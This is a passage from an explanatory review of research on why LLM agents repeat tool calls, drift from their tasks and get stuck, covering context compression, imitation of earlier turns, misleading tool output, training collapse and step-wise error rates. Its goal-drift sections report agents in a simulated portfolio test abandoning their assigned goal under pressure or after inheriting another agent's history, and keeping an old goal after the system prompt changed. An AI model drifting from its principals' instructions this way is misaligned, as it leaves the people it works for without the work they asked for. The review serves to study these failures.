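Missing records can't explain why an agent loops when it has its full history. With the full history, Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 29.0% of its runs on CodeGym. With summaries, a similar share, about a quarter of runs, repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Compression therefore adds to a looping problem that the agent already has.

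Agents loop partly because a small risk of repeating an action at each step adds up over a run. Runs with the full history averaged about 12 steps, so a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step would make a third of them loop. This comparison is rough because the 3.3% comes from compressed histories and leaves out repeats of older calls.

The record of an action also becomes less effective at preventing repeats as more history follows it. At the looping points, the agent repeated an action in 4.9% of samples right after taking it, and in 16.5% once more history had accumulated. In full-history runs, exact repeats made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

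An explicit log of past actions barely helps prevent looping. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of summary that add a record of earlier actions, and Qwen3-8B still looped in 52.0%, 54.0% and 62.7% of runs, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary summary. With such a log, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped in 64.4% of the runs in which compression occurred, the highest rate of the five compression methods tested on it.

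The failure of logs in real runs is puzzling, because a short record works well at a single decision. At another 150 looping points, with 16 samples each at temperature 0.7, Qwen3-8B repeated the action in 15.3% of samples with the original record and 43.3% with no record. The rate was 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 16.5% with the same statement inside the summary. The logs in real runs may have failed because they were incomplete or because the relevant entry was hard to find among many others, but Chen and colleagues don't test these explanations.

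A long history can also encourage repetition by giving the model its own earlier responses to imitate. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined agents' attention in eight environments, including a maze, a web shop and several games. While writing a new turn, the model attended unusually strongly to the same position in its earlier turns, so the tenth word would draw on roughly the tenth word of previous responses. Attention to earlier responses grew with the history, while attention to the observations stayed fairly stable. Wan and colleagues suggest that the model treats its past turns like worked examples in a prompt.

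Their results show that a longer history can hurt performance. At temperature 0.8, with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. It scored 68.9 when the harness let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to one. Adding a summary at each cut gave 68.8, so the shorter history may account for most of the benefit of summaries in these environments. However, GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. The scores measure success rather than repeated calls, and the attention patterns don't establish that imitation caused the difference.

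A similar method worked less well on CodeGym. Cutting the history from 12 rounds to six gave Qwen3-8B a loop rate of 37.0%, lower than with summaries but higher than with the full history. The history was cut in only 44% of runs. Old turns record what an agent has done but also give it a pattern to copy, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. In a maze, an agent may mostly need its current position, whereas an agent counting servers on a grid has to know which ones it has already counted.

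Some agents repeat a call because they keep checking a result they already have. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions about data in files, databases, documents and the web, with up to 300 steps per question and each provider's default settings. In one condition, the harness replaced the agent's history after every step with a short working memory of the goal, the completed work and the computed values. One question asked which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. GPT-5.5 normally answered it in five to seven calls. With only the working memory, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then kept verifying it for about 300 more actions.

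The reasons for repeating differed between models. When agents used the working memory, 81% of repeated actions by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rechecked a result that was still in it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the figure was only 14%, and most of their repeats fetched information that a rewrite of the memory had dropped. A better summary could help the Gemini and GLM agents, but it would do little for an agent that rechecks an answer it already has.

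### When the environment looks the same as before

A failed action often leaves the environment unchanged, so the next observation is the same as the last one and nothing in it suggests a different action. Similarly, the CodeGym agent kept finding the same unvisited server because each search returned the server it had not yet marked.

Zenkri and Brock propose this as an explanation for the loops in their mechanical puzzle, the Lockbox. Each of its four parts can move only when certain others are in the right position, and the agent has to discover these dependencies by trial and error. They first had OpenAI's o1 operate a real puzzle through a robot arm. The model solved eight of ten trials with camera images and eight of ten with an exact description of the parts. It reached that success rate within 11 moves with images and 15 with the description, although it misread about 22% of outcomes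 from the images and 5% from the description. With ten trials per condition, the difference in speed could be due to chance.

They then tested whether errors in perception could help. GPT-4o worked on a simulated version, which reported the opposite of the true outcome after each move with a fixed probability. They ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates. With accurate reports, the model solved 23.3% of trials, and about 80% of all trials contained a loop, meaning a repeated sequence of at least three moves. When 40% of the reports were false, the success rate was about 66%, 2.85 times as high, and loops were about 26% less common. At higher error rates, success fell and loops became more common again.

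A false report that a stuck part has moved could well break a loop by making the situation look new, but Zenkri and Brock did not test this explanation separately. False reports may have raised the success rate for some other reason, such as by making the agent try more parts. Loops would then have become less common anyway, because a solved trial needs no further moves and so leaves less room for a sequence to recur. A more direct test would keep the reports true but vary them, for example by adding how many times the same move has failed.

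### When the tool's output is misleading

An agent can also repeat a call because the tool's output makes it seem that another try might work. Suppose the shop from the billing example has 500 orders in a database, and the agent needs all of them to find the customers who were charged the wrong discount. It writes a correct query, but the tool displays only the first 20 rows and doesn't mention a limit. The agent sees that rows are missing and runs the query again. It gets the same 20 rows, with no error message indicating that repeating the query is pointless.

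*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, a blog post by armincat (2026) at the software company Funnel, describes two runs in which the company's internal data agent kept repeating a query that had already worked. Funnel randomly assigned each of the agent's new tasks to either the open-weight model GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. Both runs used GLM-5.2, which executed the same database query 113 times in one and 254 times in the other, and every call succeeded. In one of the runs, the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. armincat doesn't say which run this was or explain the other.

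The tool can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 coped with most of the same problems. GLM-5.2 averaged 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus. Each GLM-5.2 model call took 7.8 seconds, less than half as long as an Opus call, but GLM-5.2 took 14% longer to finish a task. Funnel also found that some of its saved instructions referred to database tables and fields that didn't exist. An agent following them would look for something it could never find, so the result again depends on whether the model recognises that the instruction is wrong.

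### When training narrows behaviour

Training can make a model more repetitive before it starts a task. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on a gambling task, two grid puzzles and a web shop, with at most five turns per attempt. Early in training, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the gambling options might mean and how much they would pay, but later it gave nearly the same reasoning every time. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap" and suggest that training had rewarded a few shortcuts until they displaced all other reasoning.

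Part of the problem is that uniform behaviour gives the training little to learn from. In GRPO, one of the two methods they used, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training compares their rewards. Attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts. A positive score makes the behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, none stands out and the comparison gives no direction.

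A loss of variety can also precede a loss of performance. In one grid puzzle, trained with PPO, the spread of rewards dropped sharply after 40 training steps, but the average reward held up until about step 90. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards, this collapse didn't occur.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a related failure in which the model's reasoning stops depending on the task. The paper tests for this by checking whether reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it. With 64 possible inputs, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time, and accuracy falls towards that level when the reasoning follows the same template whatever the input.

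Both studies concern behaviour that becomes uniform during training, and neither measures repeated calls within a run. The connection to action loops is plausible but indirect. If a model's reasoning hardly responds to its input, the model is unlikely to choose a different action after one fails.

### Do loops cause failure?

In all six models for which Chen and colleagues report the comparison, runs that loop fail more often than runs that don't. The figures are for CodeGym with summarised history, at the same thresholds as before, with 1,400 tokens for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

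| Model | Runs | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,500 | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 300 | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 300 | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 300 | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Differences in task difficulty could produce this pattern even if loops didn't cause failures. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 35% chance of a loop and a 60% chance of failure, and half are hard, with an 80% chance of a loop and a 95% chance of failure. If looping has no effect on failure within either half, 84% of looping runs and 68% of loop-free runs fail, almost exactly the figures for Qwen3-8B. Compression could also produce the pattern, because a summary that drops a result can lead to both a repeated call and a wrong answer.

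Some evidence suggests that looping depends more on the task than on the agent's habits. Sourati and colleagues tried to predict which runs would loop when the harness used a working memory. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a looping run above a loop-free one. The length of the same agent's normal run on the task had an AUC of 0.79, and the amount of computation the task required had an AUC of 0.76. The agent's usual habits, such as giving up early, had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks with one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks with eleven or more.

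Comparing runs on the same task would separate difficulty from looping. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares successful and failed runs by different coding agents on the same task, as well as runs by the same agent on different tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that when Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for difficulty across 9,374 runs, the link between long runs and failure reversed. That result is about run length, but looping runs are also longer. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 10.5 more actions than its loop-free runs, and only 6.5 of those were exact repeats.

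Agents may repeat failed calls about as often in successful runs as in failed ones. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors in both. Some of those retries may have used different arguments, so they wouldn't be exact repeats.

The strongest evidence on whether loops reduce success comes from experiments that reduce the loops. The CodeGym harness that blocked repeated calls prevented most repeats from being executed, but success hardly changed, at 25.3% compared with 25.1%. Qwen3-8B still wasted steps proposing the calls, so this result shows only that executing them did little additional harm.

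Training the agent not to propose repeats is a better test, because the agent can use those steps for other work. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate fell to 6.1%, but success still hardly changed, at 25.9%. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, similar training cut loops by at least two thirds and raised success by about 7 percentage points. The training may have changed more than looping, so these results don't prove that loops caused the earlier failures. But they suggest that the 8B model loops mostly on tasks it would fail anyway, while loops make the larger models fail some tasks they could otherwise solve.

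## How an agent's reasoning drifts from its task

The billing agent drifted from its task when it stopped looking for the double discount and wrote a currency option. Researchers also use "drift" for text that becomes less accurate as it goes on, and for agents that lose track of earlier instructions and findings. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators have no general criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are still at an early stage. Goal drift is hard to measure partly because a good agent changes its subgoals as it learns more, so a measure has to separate a sensible change of plan from a departure from the task.

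### Text that becomes less accurate

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) defines semantic drift as text moving away from the subject of the prompt and increasingly losing relevance, coherence or truthfulness. This is broader than drifting from a task, since a false statement can still be on topic. The researchers had Llama 2 70B write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people, each at most 500 tokens long, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A second model split each biography into single facts, which the researchers' software checked against a knowledge source.

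Their score measures how well a single cut separates correct facts from incorrect ones. If a biography has N facts, C(k) is the number of correct facts among the first k, and W(k) is the number of wrong facts among the rest, then

SD = max over k of ½ × [C(k) / k + W(k) / (N − k)]

The score is 1 if every correct fact comes before every wrong one. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78, although 54% of GPT-4's facts were correct compared with 45% of Llama 2 70B's. The 7B and 13B Llama 2 models scored 0.76 and 0.77.

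Spataru and colleagues expect a score of about 0.5 for a text without any clear order, but choosing the best cut raises it. Suppose only the first, fourth, sixth and ninth of a biography's ten facts are correct. The facts don't obviously shift from correct to incorrect, yet a cut after the first fact gives ½ × (1/1 + 6/9), or 0.83. Requiring at least three facts on each side of the cut lowers the score to 0.63. With that restriction, about 45% of Llama's biographies still scored above 0.75.

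They also shuffled the facts in the high-scoring biographies to see how often chance would produce the same score. The main text gives an average probability below 0.02 and an appendix gives 0.02%, but either figure means the order in these biographies is unlikely to be accidental. Accuracy could still fall simply because biographies open with easy facts, such as a person's occupation, and move on to obscure ones. In 37% of the biographies, the best cut fell within the first tenth of the facts, which looks more like a model running out of knowledge than one gradually drifting.

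### A subgoal that displaces the goal

For agents, drift usually means pursuing a subgoal at the expense of the overall task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress before it could answer a question. Its first search found her, but the agent ran three more searches on the same film instead of moving on. In another example, an agent checking other agents' answers kept rejecting ones that already met the goal. This kind of drift is hard to detect because each action looks reasonable on its own.

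Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for drift by having an agent manage a simulated stock portfolio. Its instructions are either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Each stock suits only one of the two goals, so an agent that drifts puts money in the wrong stocks. In one setting, the agent receives news articles and emails that favour the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

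Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. Each test run has a matching baseline run without pressure, and

drift through action = max(0, φ in the baseline run − φ in the test run)

If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, applies when the agent already holds stocks that no longer suit its goal. If ψ is the share of such stocks in the final portfolio,

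drift through inaction = max(0, ψ in the test run − ψ in the baseline run)

Because neither score can be negative, random variation alone can produce a positive average. If the difference between two runs is +0.1 half the time and -0.1 the other half, the average score is 0.05 even with no real drift.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds and 30 time steps of pressure. Scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was lower emissions. A stronger prompt telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

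The stronger prompt was less effective when the agent had to switch goals. In this version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step, then had to notice when that phase was over and spend the last ten steps reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after a 64-step phase, and drifted only slightly through inaction. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

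To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model and measure, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain most of it. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted. This suggests that agents drift by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, similar to Wan and colleagues' suggestion that agents imitate their past turns as examples. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

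### Newer models inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their score uses only the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that suit the goal − money in the others) / total budget

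An agent that puts 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones gets a drift score of 0.2. In tests with 30 steps of pressure, ten seeds, an explicit prompt and default settings, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. All the newer models stayed at or near zero.

The models did less well when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini manage the portfolio for 30 steps, then gave its history to another model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have changed the ranking.

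Inaction was again a problem in a harder version where the temporary goal lasted 32 steps. Most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the system prompt after 15 steps with one that set the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with thinking mostly switched to the new one. The test is somewhat artificial because the new prompt appears at the start of the context, as if it had always been there, so the model's earlier actions contradict it.

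How often a model obeys its system prompt doesn't predict very well whether it will resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, but it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. These are all 2025 models, and stronger models released since may behave differently.

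### Instructions and findings lost over many turns

An agent can also lose part of its task when the user gives the instructions gradually. Laban and colleagues (2025) compared models on tasks with complete instructions and on the same tasks revealed over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average across six kinds of generation task when the instructions came gradually, according to *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to models answering before they had all the information and then relying too much on their earlier answers.

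This drop may occur even when the model has forgotten nothing. If a shop owner asks for a discount function and says in the next message that it must not apply to gift cards, an agent that wrote the function immediately had to guess whether gift cards were included. The problem arises if the agent then patches the old code instead of revising its guess.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) examines the harder case of users deleting or replacing parts of a request. Agents did worse on these tasks than on matched tasks without revisions, and much worse than in a control with the same number of turns, so conversation length can't be the whole explanation. They often dropped deleted goals correctly, but in function-calling tasks a common error was to put a replacement value in the wrong place, such as entering a new delivery date as the order date. When the researchers added more outdated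 information, scores fell sharply in code and mathematics but rose in function calling.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two problems that a general drift score would combine. In *commitment drift*, the intention is missing from later contexts. In *binding drift*, the intention and the thing it refers to are both present, but the model connects them wrongly. If a summary omits "make the failing test pass", the billing agent has commitment drift. If the summary includes the sentence but the agent applies it to a different test, the agent has binding drift. Restoring the sentence would help only with commitment drift.

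Agents can forget findings as well as instructions. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of States*, studied reasoning methods on diagnostic tasks, such as finding the cause of a fault in a computer system. They use "context drift" to mean that an agent forgets how far its investigation has got. This drift causes action loops, in which the agent calls the same tools again or returns to explanations it has already ruled out.

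### When a decline is not drift

Long tasks fail more often than short ones, but this alone is not evidence of drift. If an agent gets each step right with a constant probability p and can't correct a mistake, its probability of completing n steps is

pⁿ

With p = 0.8, the agent completes about 3% of 16-step tasks even though it is no less reliable at the last step than at the first. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

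n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps without a mistake at 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a large improvement in the ability to stay on task.

Some of the strongest models of 2026 still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for interactive 3D worlds, reports that on one task GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 execution steps as it did at short lengths. The same model's scores fell least when it worked through OpenAI's Codex software. A constant error rate per step could produce this kind of decline, so the result doesn't show that the model drifted from the task.

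Drift should make errors more likely as a run goes on, but a graph of success against task length can't reliably show this increase. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can hide it. Suppose an agent's error rate stays constant within each task, at 1% per step on half its tasks and 20% on the other half. The agent completes 51% of 10-step tasks and 41% of 20-step tasks. Its apparent error rate is 6.6% per step for the first ten steps but only 2% for the next ten, because most runs still free of errors by then are on the easier tasks.

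Zhao proves that curves based on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, are compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate during a task. Some analysts had concluded from these curves that the rate falls. Researchers need to score the steps within a run to tell these possibilities apart.

### Does the error rate rise?

Sinha and colleagues scored individual steps on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of English words, each paired with a number. At every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. An update counts as correct if it adds the right number to the model's previous total, so an earlier mistake doesn't make every later answer wrong. For example, if the model wrongly has 50 and must add 7, then 57 is correct.

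When run without thinking, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families became less accurate over successive turns. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. This is good evidence that the error rate rose, although the models never switched to a different task.

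The results of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) are harder to interpret. Mittal tested nine models in 10,664 runs at a fixed temperature. In three of the four tasks, the agent tracked account balances, followed a variable or edited a short string. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes. The formula pⁿ fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. This doesn't show that the error rate was constant, because neither of the other two curves represents an error rate that rises slowly.

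Mittal reports such a rise. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. However, the paper doesn't explain how it scores steps that follow an error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how one early mistake, such as a missing filter in a table, can spoil later steps that reuse the table. If all steps after an error count as wrong, accuracy falls even when the error rate is constant. With a 2% chance of a first error at each step, 90% of the first ten steps would count as correct, but only 60% of steps 21 to 30.

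The hidden-chain task provides a separate check. If the error rate per step is constant, the success rate on 16 steps should be the square of the rate on eight. The table compares this prediction with the measured rates for the three models that did best at eight steps.

| Model | 8 steps, measured | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
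| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

All three models did worse than predicted. The rates appear to come from only 15 runs each, so the gap for DeepSeek-V3 could be chance, but the gaps for the other two models are too large for that. These results contradict a simple version of Mittal's law on the task that most resembles an agent's work.

Mittal's projections for real benchmarks don't follow from the formula either. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 42% at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. Perhaps Mittal averaged separate projections for each model and task, in which case a few very reliable combinations would raise the average. The projected 24% at 100 steps would then be a poor guide to how any particular agent performs.

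The comparison of eight and 16 steps assumes that the first half of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before. Each 48-step problem began with the steps of a 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and a temperature of 1, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and 573 on the long one. For gpt-oss-20B, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in 96-step problems than in 48-step ones.

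A longer task can therefore make even the opening steps it shares with a shorter one harder, so a steep fall in success doesn't prove that errors become more likely as a run proceeds. For this reason, Zhao also compared the two halves of the same runs. If the error rate didn't rise, the share of completely correct 48-step runs should be at least as high as each problem's squared success rate at 24 steps, averaged over all problems. The actual share was about 50 percentage points lower, so the error rate rose for at least some problems on this task. Both models are small and neither was acting as an agent, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models or agents.

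### Learning from its own mistakes in the wrong way

Sinha and colleagues suggest that models imitate their own errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. To test this, they wrote false histories for the running-total task, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. The histories were the same length and differed only in their answers, so the drop in accuracy came from the earlier errors and not from a longer history.

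The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B also became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. When the history was correct, they were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone did little harm. A model learns in training to continue text consistently, and another mistake is the most consistent way to continue a history full of mistakes.

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, and the harness had removed the earlier reasoning from the context. Menon and colleagues likewise found that thinking generally protected against inherited drift. Zhao's models also used thinking, but their error rate still rose. They worked through the whole chain in one response, so any early mistakes in their reasoning stayed in the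 context.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, show why removing errors from an agent's history to prevent further errors can backfire when the agent changes its environment. They took 319 points in planning tasks where an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant in a weekly schedule. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over for up to 24 steps, with different versions of the history but the wrong value still in place. The researchers measured the share of the next few open or wrong entries that the agents got right.

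A note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the edited history falsely showed that the agent had originally entered the correct value, the share fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. Both edits included the correct value, but the false history gave the agent no reason to repair the entry. The edits also differed in other ways, including where the value appeared and who seemed to have written it, so the false account may not explain the whole difference.

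A second experiment changed the environment as well as the history. In AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, agents read a message saying that an earlier change to the database had succeeded or failed. When the change was missing, a message reporting success lowered the task success rate from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, the same message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. An agent can therefore need a record of an error even though that record can encourage further errors.

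### Losing the task in a long or shortened context

Drift seems to depend more on what the context contains than on how long it is. As a run gets longer, the original task takes up a smaller part of the context, which could weaken its influence. However, a long message of repeated tokens caused little drift in the stock-trading test, and the largest models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment performed well after 100 correct turns.

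Even a short addition to a prompt can lower a model's success if the model has to search through it. Zhao's longer arithmetic problems had longer lists of numbers and asked for more steps. To test the lists separately, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. At the recommended temperature of 0.6, the longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 percentage points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. They also made the model write 1.42 times as many tokens, so the drop could come from difficulty finding the right number or from the longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20B, the lists accounted for about half of the total effect, and asking for more steps seemed to matter too.

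Extra text may affect a model's ability to keep track of its place in a task more than its ability to carry out a step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a model that kept a written counter and read it back at every step. Inserted blocks of text damaged the counter far more than the work within each step. An agent with this problem could keep carrying out actions competently but at the wrong point in its plan.

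Shortening the context can hurt performance if it removes the plan. In one of Mittal's conditions, the harness kept only a short record of the current state and the most recent part of the history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and by 0.50 with the shortened history. Mittal suggests that the models could no longer draw on their own earlier reasoning. This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that a summary keeps only part of the recent steps' influence on the next action, but Mittal didn't test which missing information caused the drop.

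The same study compared these conditions with one in which the model received every operation in a single prompt. Success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The two are hard to separate completely because a model that carries out more steps usually also writes more text.

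### Looking for drift inside the model

Liang and colleagues tried to detect drift from a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each user message, before the agent acted. If hₜ is the state at turn t, then vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the change since the previous turn. Their first measure, *temporal curvature*, compares the directions of two successive changes:

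κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (|vₜ| × |vₜ₋₁|)

The result is 1 if both changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if the second reverses the first. The other measure, the *variance slope*, is the slope of a straight line fitted to V, the variance of the states up to each turn. It is positive if the states spread out over the conversation and negative if they draw together.

Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their recommended settings, on mathematics and coding tasks revealed in pieces and on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six combinations of task and model they compared, failed conversations had an average curvature 0.03 to 0.15 lower than successful ones. Failed conversations also had lower variance slopes, though not significantly so in the two airline comparisons. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign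 that failed agents reverse direction more often and settle too early on a narrow set of ideas.

Negative curvature can occur without the agent changing its mind. If the hidden states jumped around a fixed centre at random, curvature would average about −0.5, because states usually move back towards the centre after jumping away from it. The states also depend on what the user has just written. If a user objects to a wrong answer, the objection could cause the reversal, and the measure would then be detecting the user's reaction to a failure.

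Another limitation is that Liang and colleagues labelled conversations only as correct or incorrect, so they never compared their measures with a judgement of whether the agent had drifted. An agent that makes one calculation error while working on the right problem gets the same label as one that has abandoned the problem.

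## How an agent gets stuck without repeating itself exactly

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested whether a small change to a model's weights can stop text loops in four of Google's Gemma 4 models. These models often loop when asked for a long factual list, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the sign of a single neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in 128 responses. In the two largest models, however, changing the weights mostly replaced exact loops on difficult lists with another problem, in which the model kept correcting itself in new words until it reached the token limit.

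### Fewer loops but no more answers

The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the repeated token, then tested edits on complete responses. They sampled at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 1,536 tokens and no repetition penalty. A response counted as looping if it ended in at least three copies of a passage of 5 to 40 tokens, or if at least four consecutive list entries had the same content.

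The single-neuron edit did much less on prompts and random seeds not used to choose it, reducing loops only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses. The researchers preferred a two-neuron edit for E2B. They removed the output of three neurons in the E4B model, 1,062 neurons in the 31-billion-parameter model, and three larger blocks in the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, these edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses to new prompts. All the loops occurred on rewordings of the original prompts, and in the 26-billion-parameter model the chosen edit did no better than some random edits of the same size.

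The researchers then gave the two largest models about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for the three hardest lists, with thinking on. Each row below covers 48 responses.

| Model | Exact loops | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26 billion, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31 billion, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31 billion, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced exact loops in both models, but fewer responses finished. The drop in finished responses could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. When the researchers added a repetition penalty of 1.15 to the edited 26-billion-parameter model, exact loops rose from 10 to 14, but finished responses also rose, from 9 to 32.

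Missing knowledge is a plausible cause of the endless self-correction. A model that isn't sure of an episode title gets no new evidence from trying to recall it again, so it can't settle the question. It falls into the same semantic repetition that often comes before a text loop, but its wording never becomes fixed. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they could by including the missing titles in the prompt.

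The edit to the 31-billion model may also have removed a useful check. At 4,000 tokens, the unedited model produced a complete list of constellations in five of eight responses. Before answering, it checked the last letters of the alphabet for missing names and found none. The edited model completed the list only once and usually skipped this check. The detector had counted some of these checks as loops because they contained several consecutive lines of "(none)".

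Training a model not to loop can still leave it stuck. The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-4B with Liquid AI's method and tested it on 400 new prompts. Liquid AI's detector found loops in 181 of the original model's responses and none in the retrained model's. But on 113 of those 181 prompts, the retrained model still ran to the token limit. Some of these responses may have needed more tokens, since at least 124 of the original model's responses reached the limit without a detected loop.

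### Measuring progress instead of repetition

One way to measure progress is the distance to the goal. Let d(s) be the smallest number of steps needed to finish from state s. The progress over the last w steps is then

d(sₜ₋w) − d(sₜ)

An agent is stuck if its distance from the goal stays the same or grows for long enough. In WikiRace, a game in which an agent follows links from one Wikipedia article to another, the distance is the number of clicks on the shortest remaining route. An evaluator can also use this distance to check whether an agent recovers after a loop. For most tasks nobody knows the shortest route, so an evaluator might count completed subgoals or new information instead.

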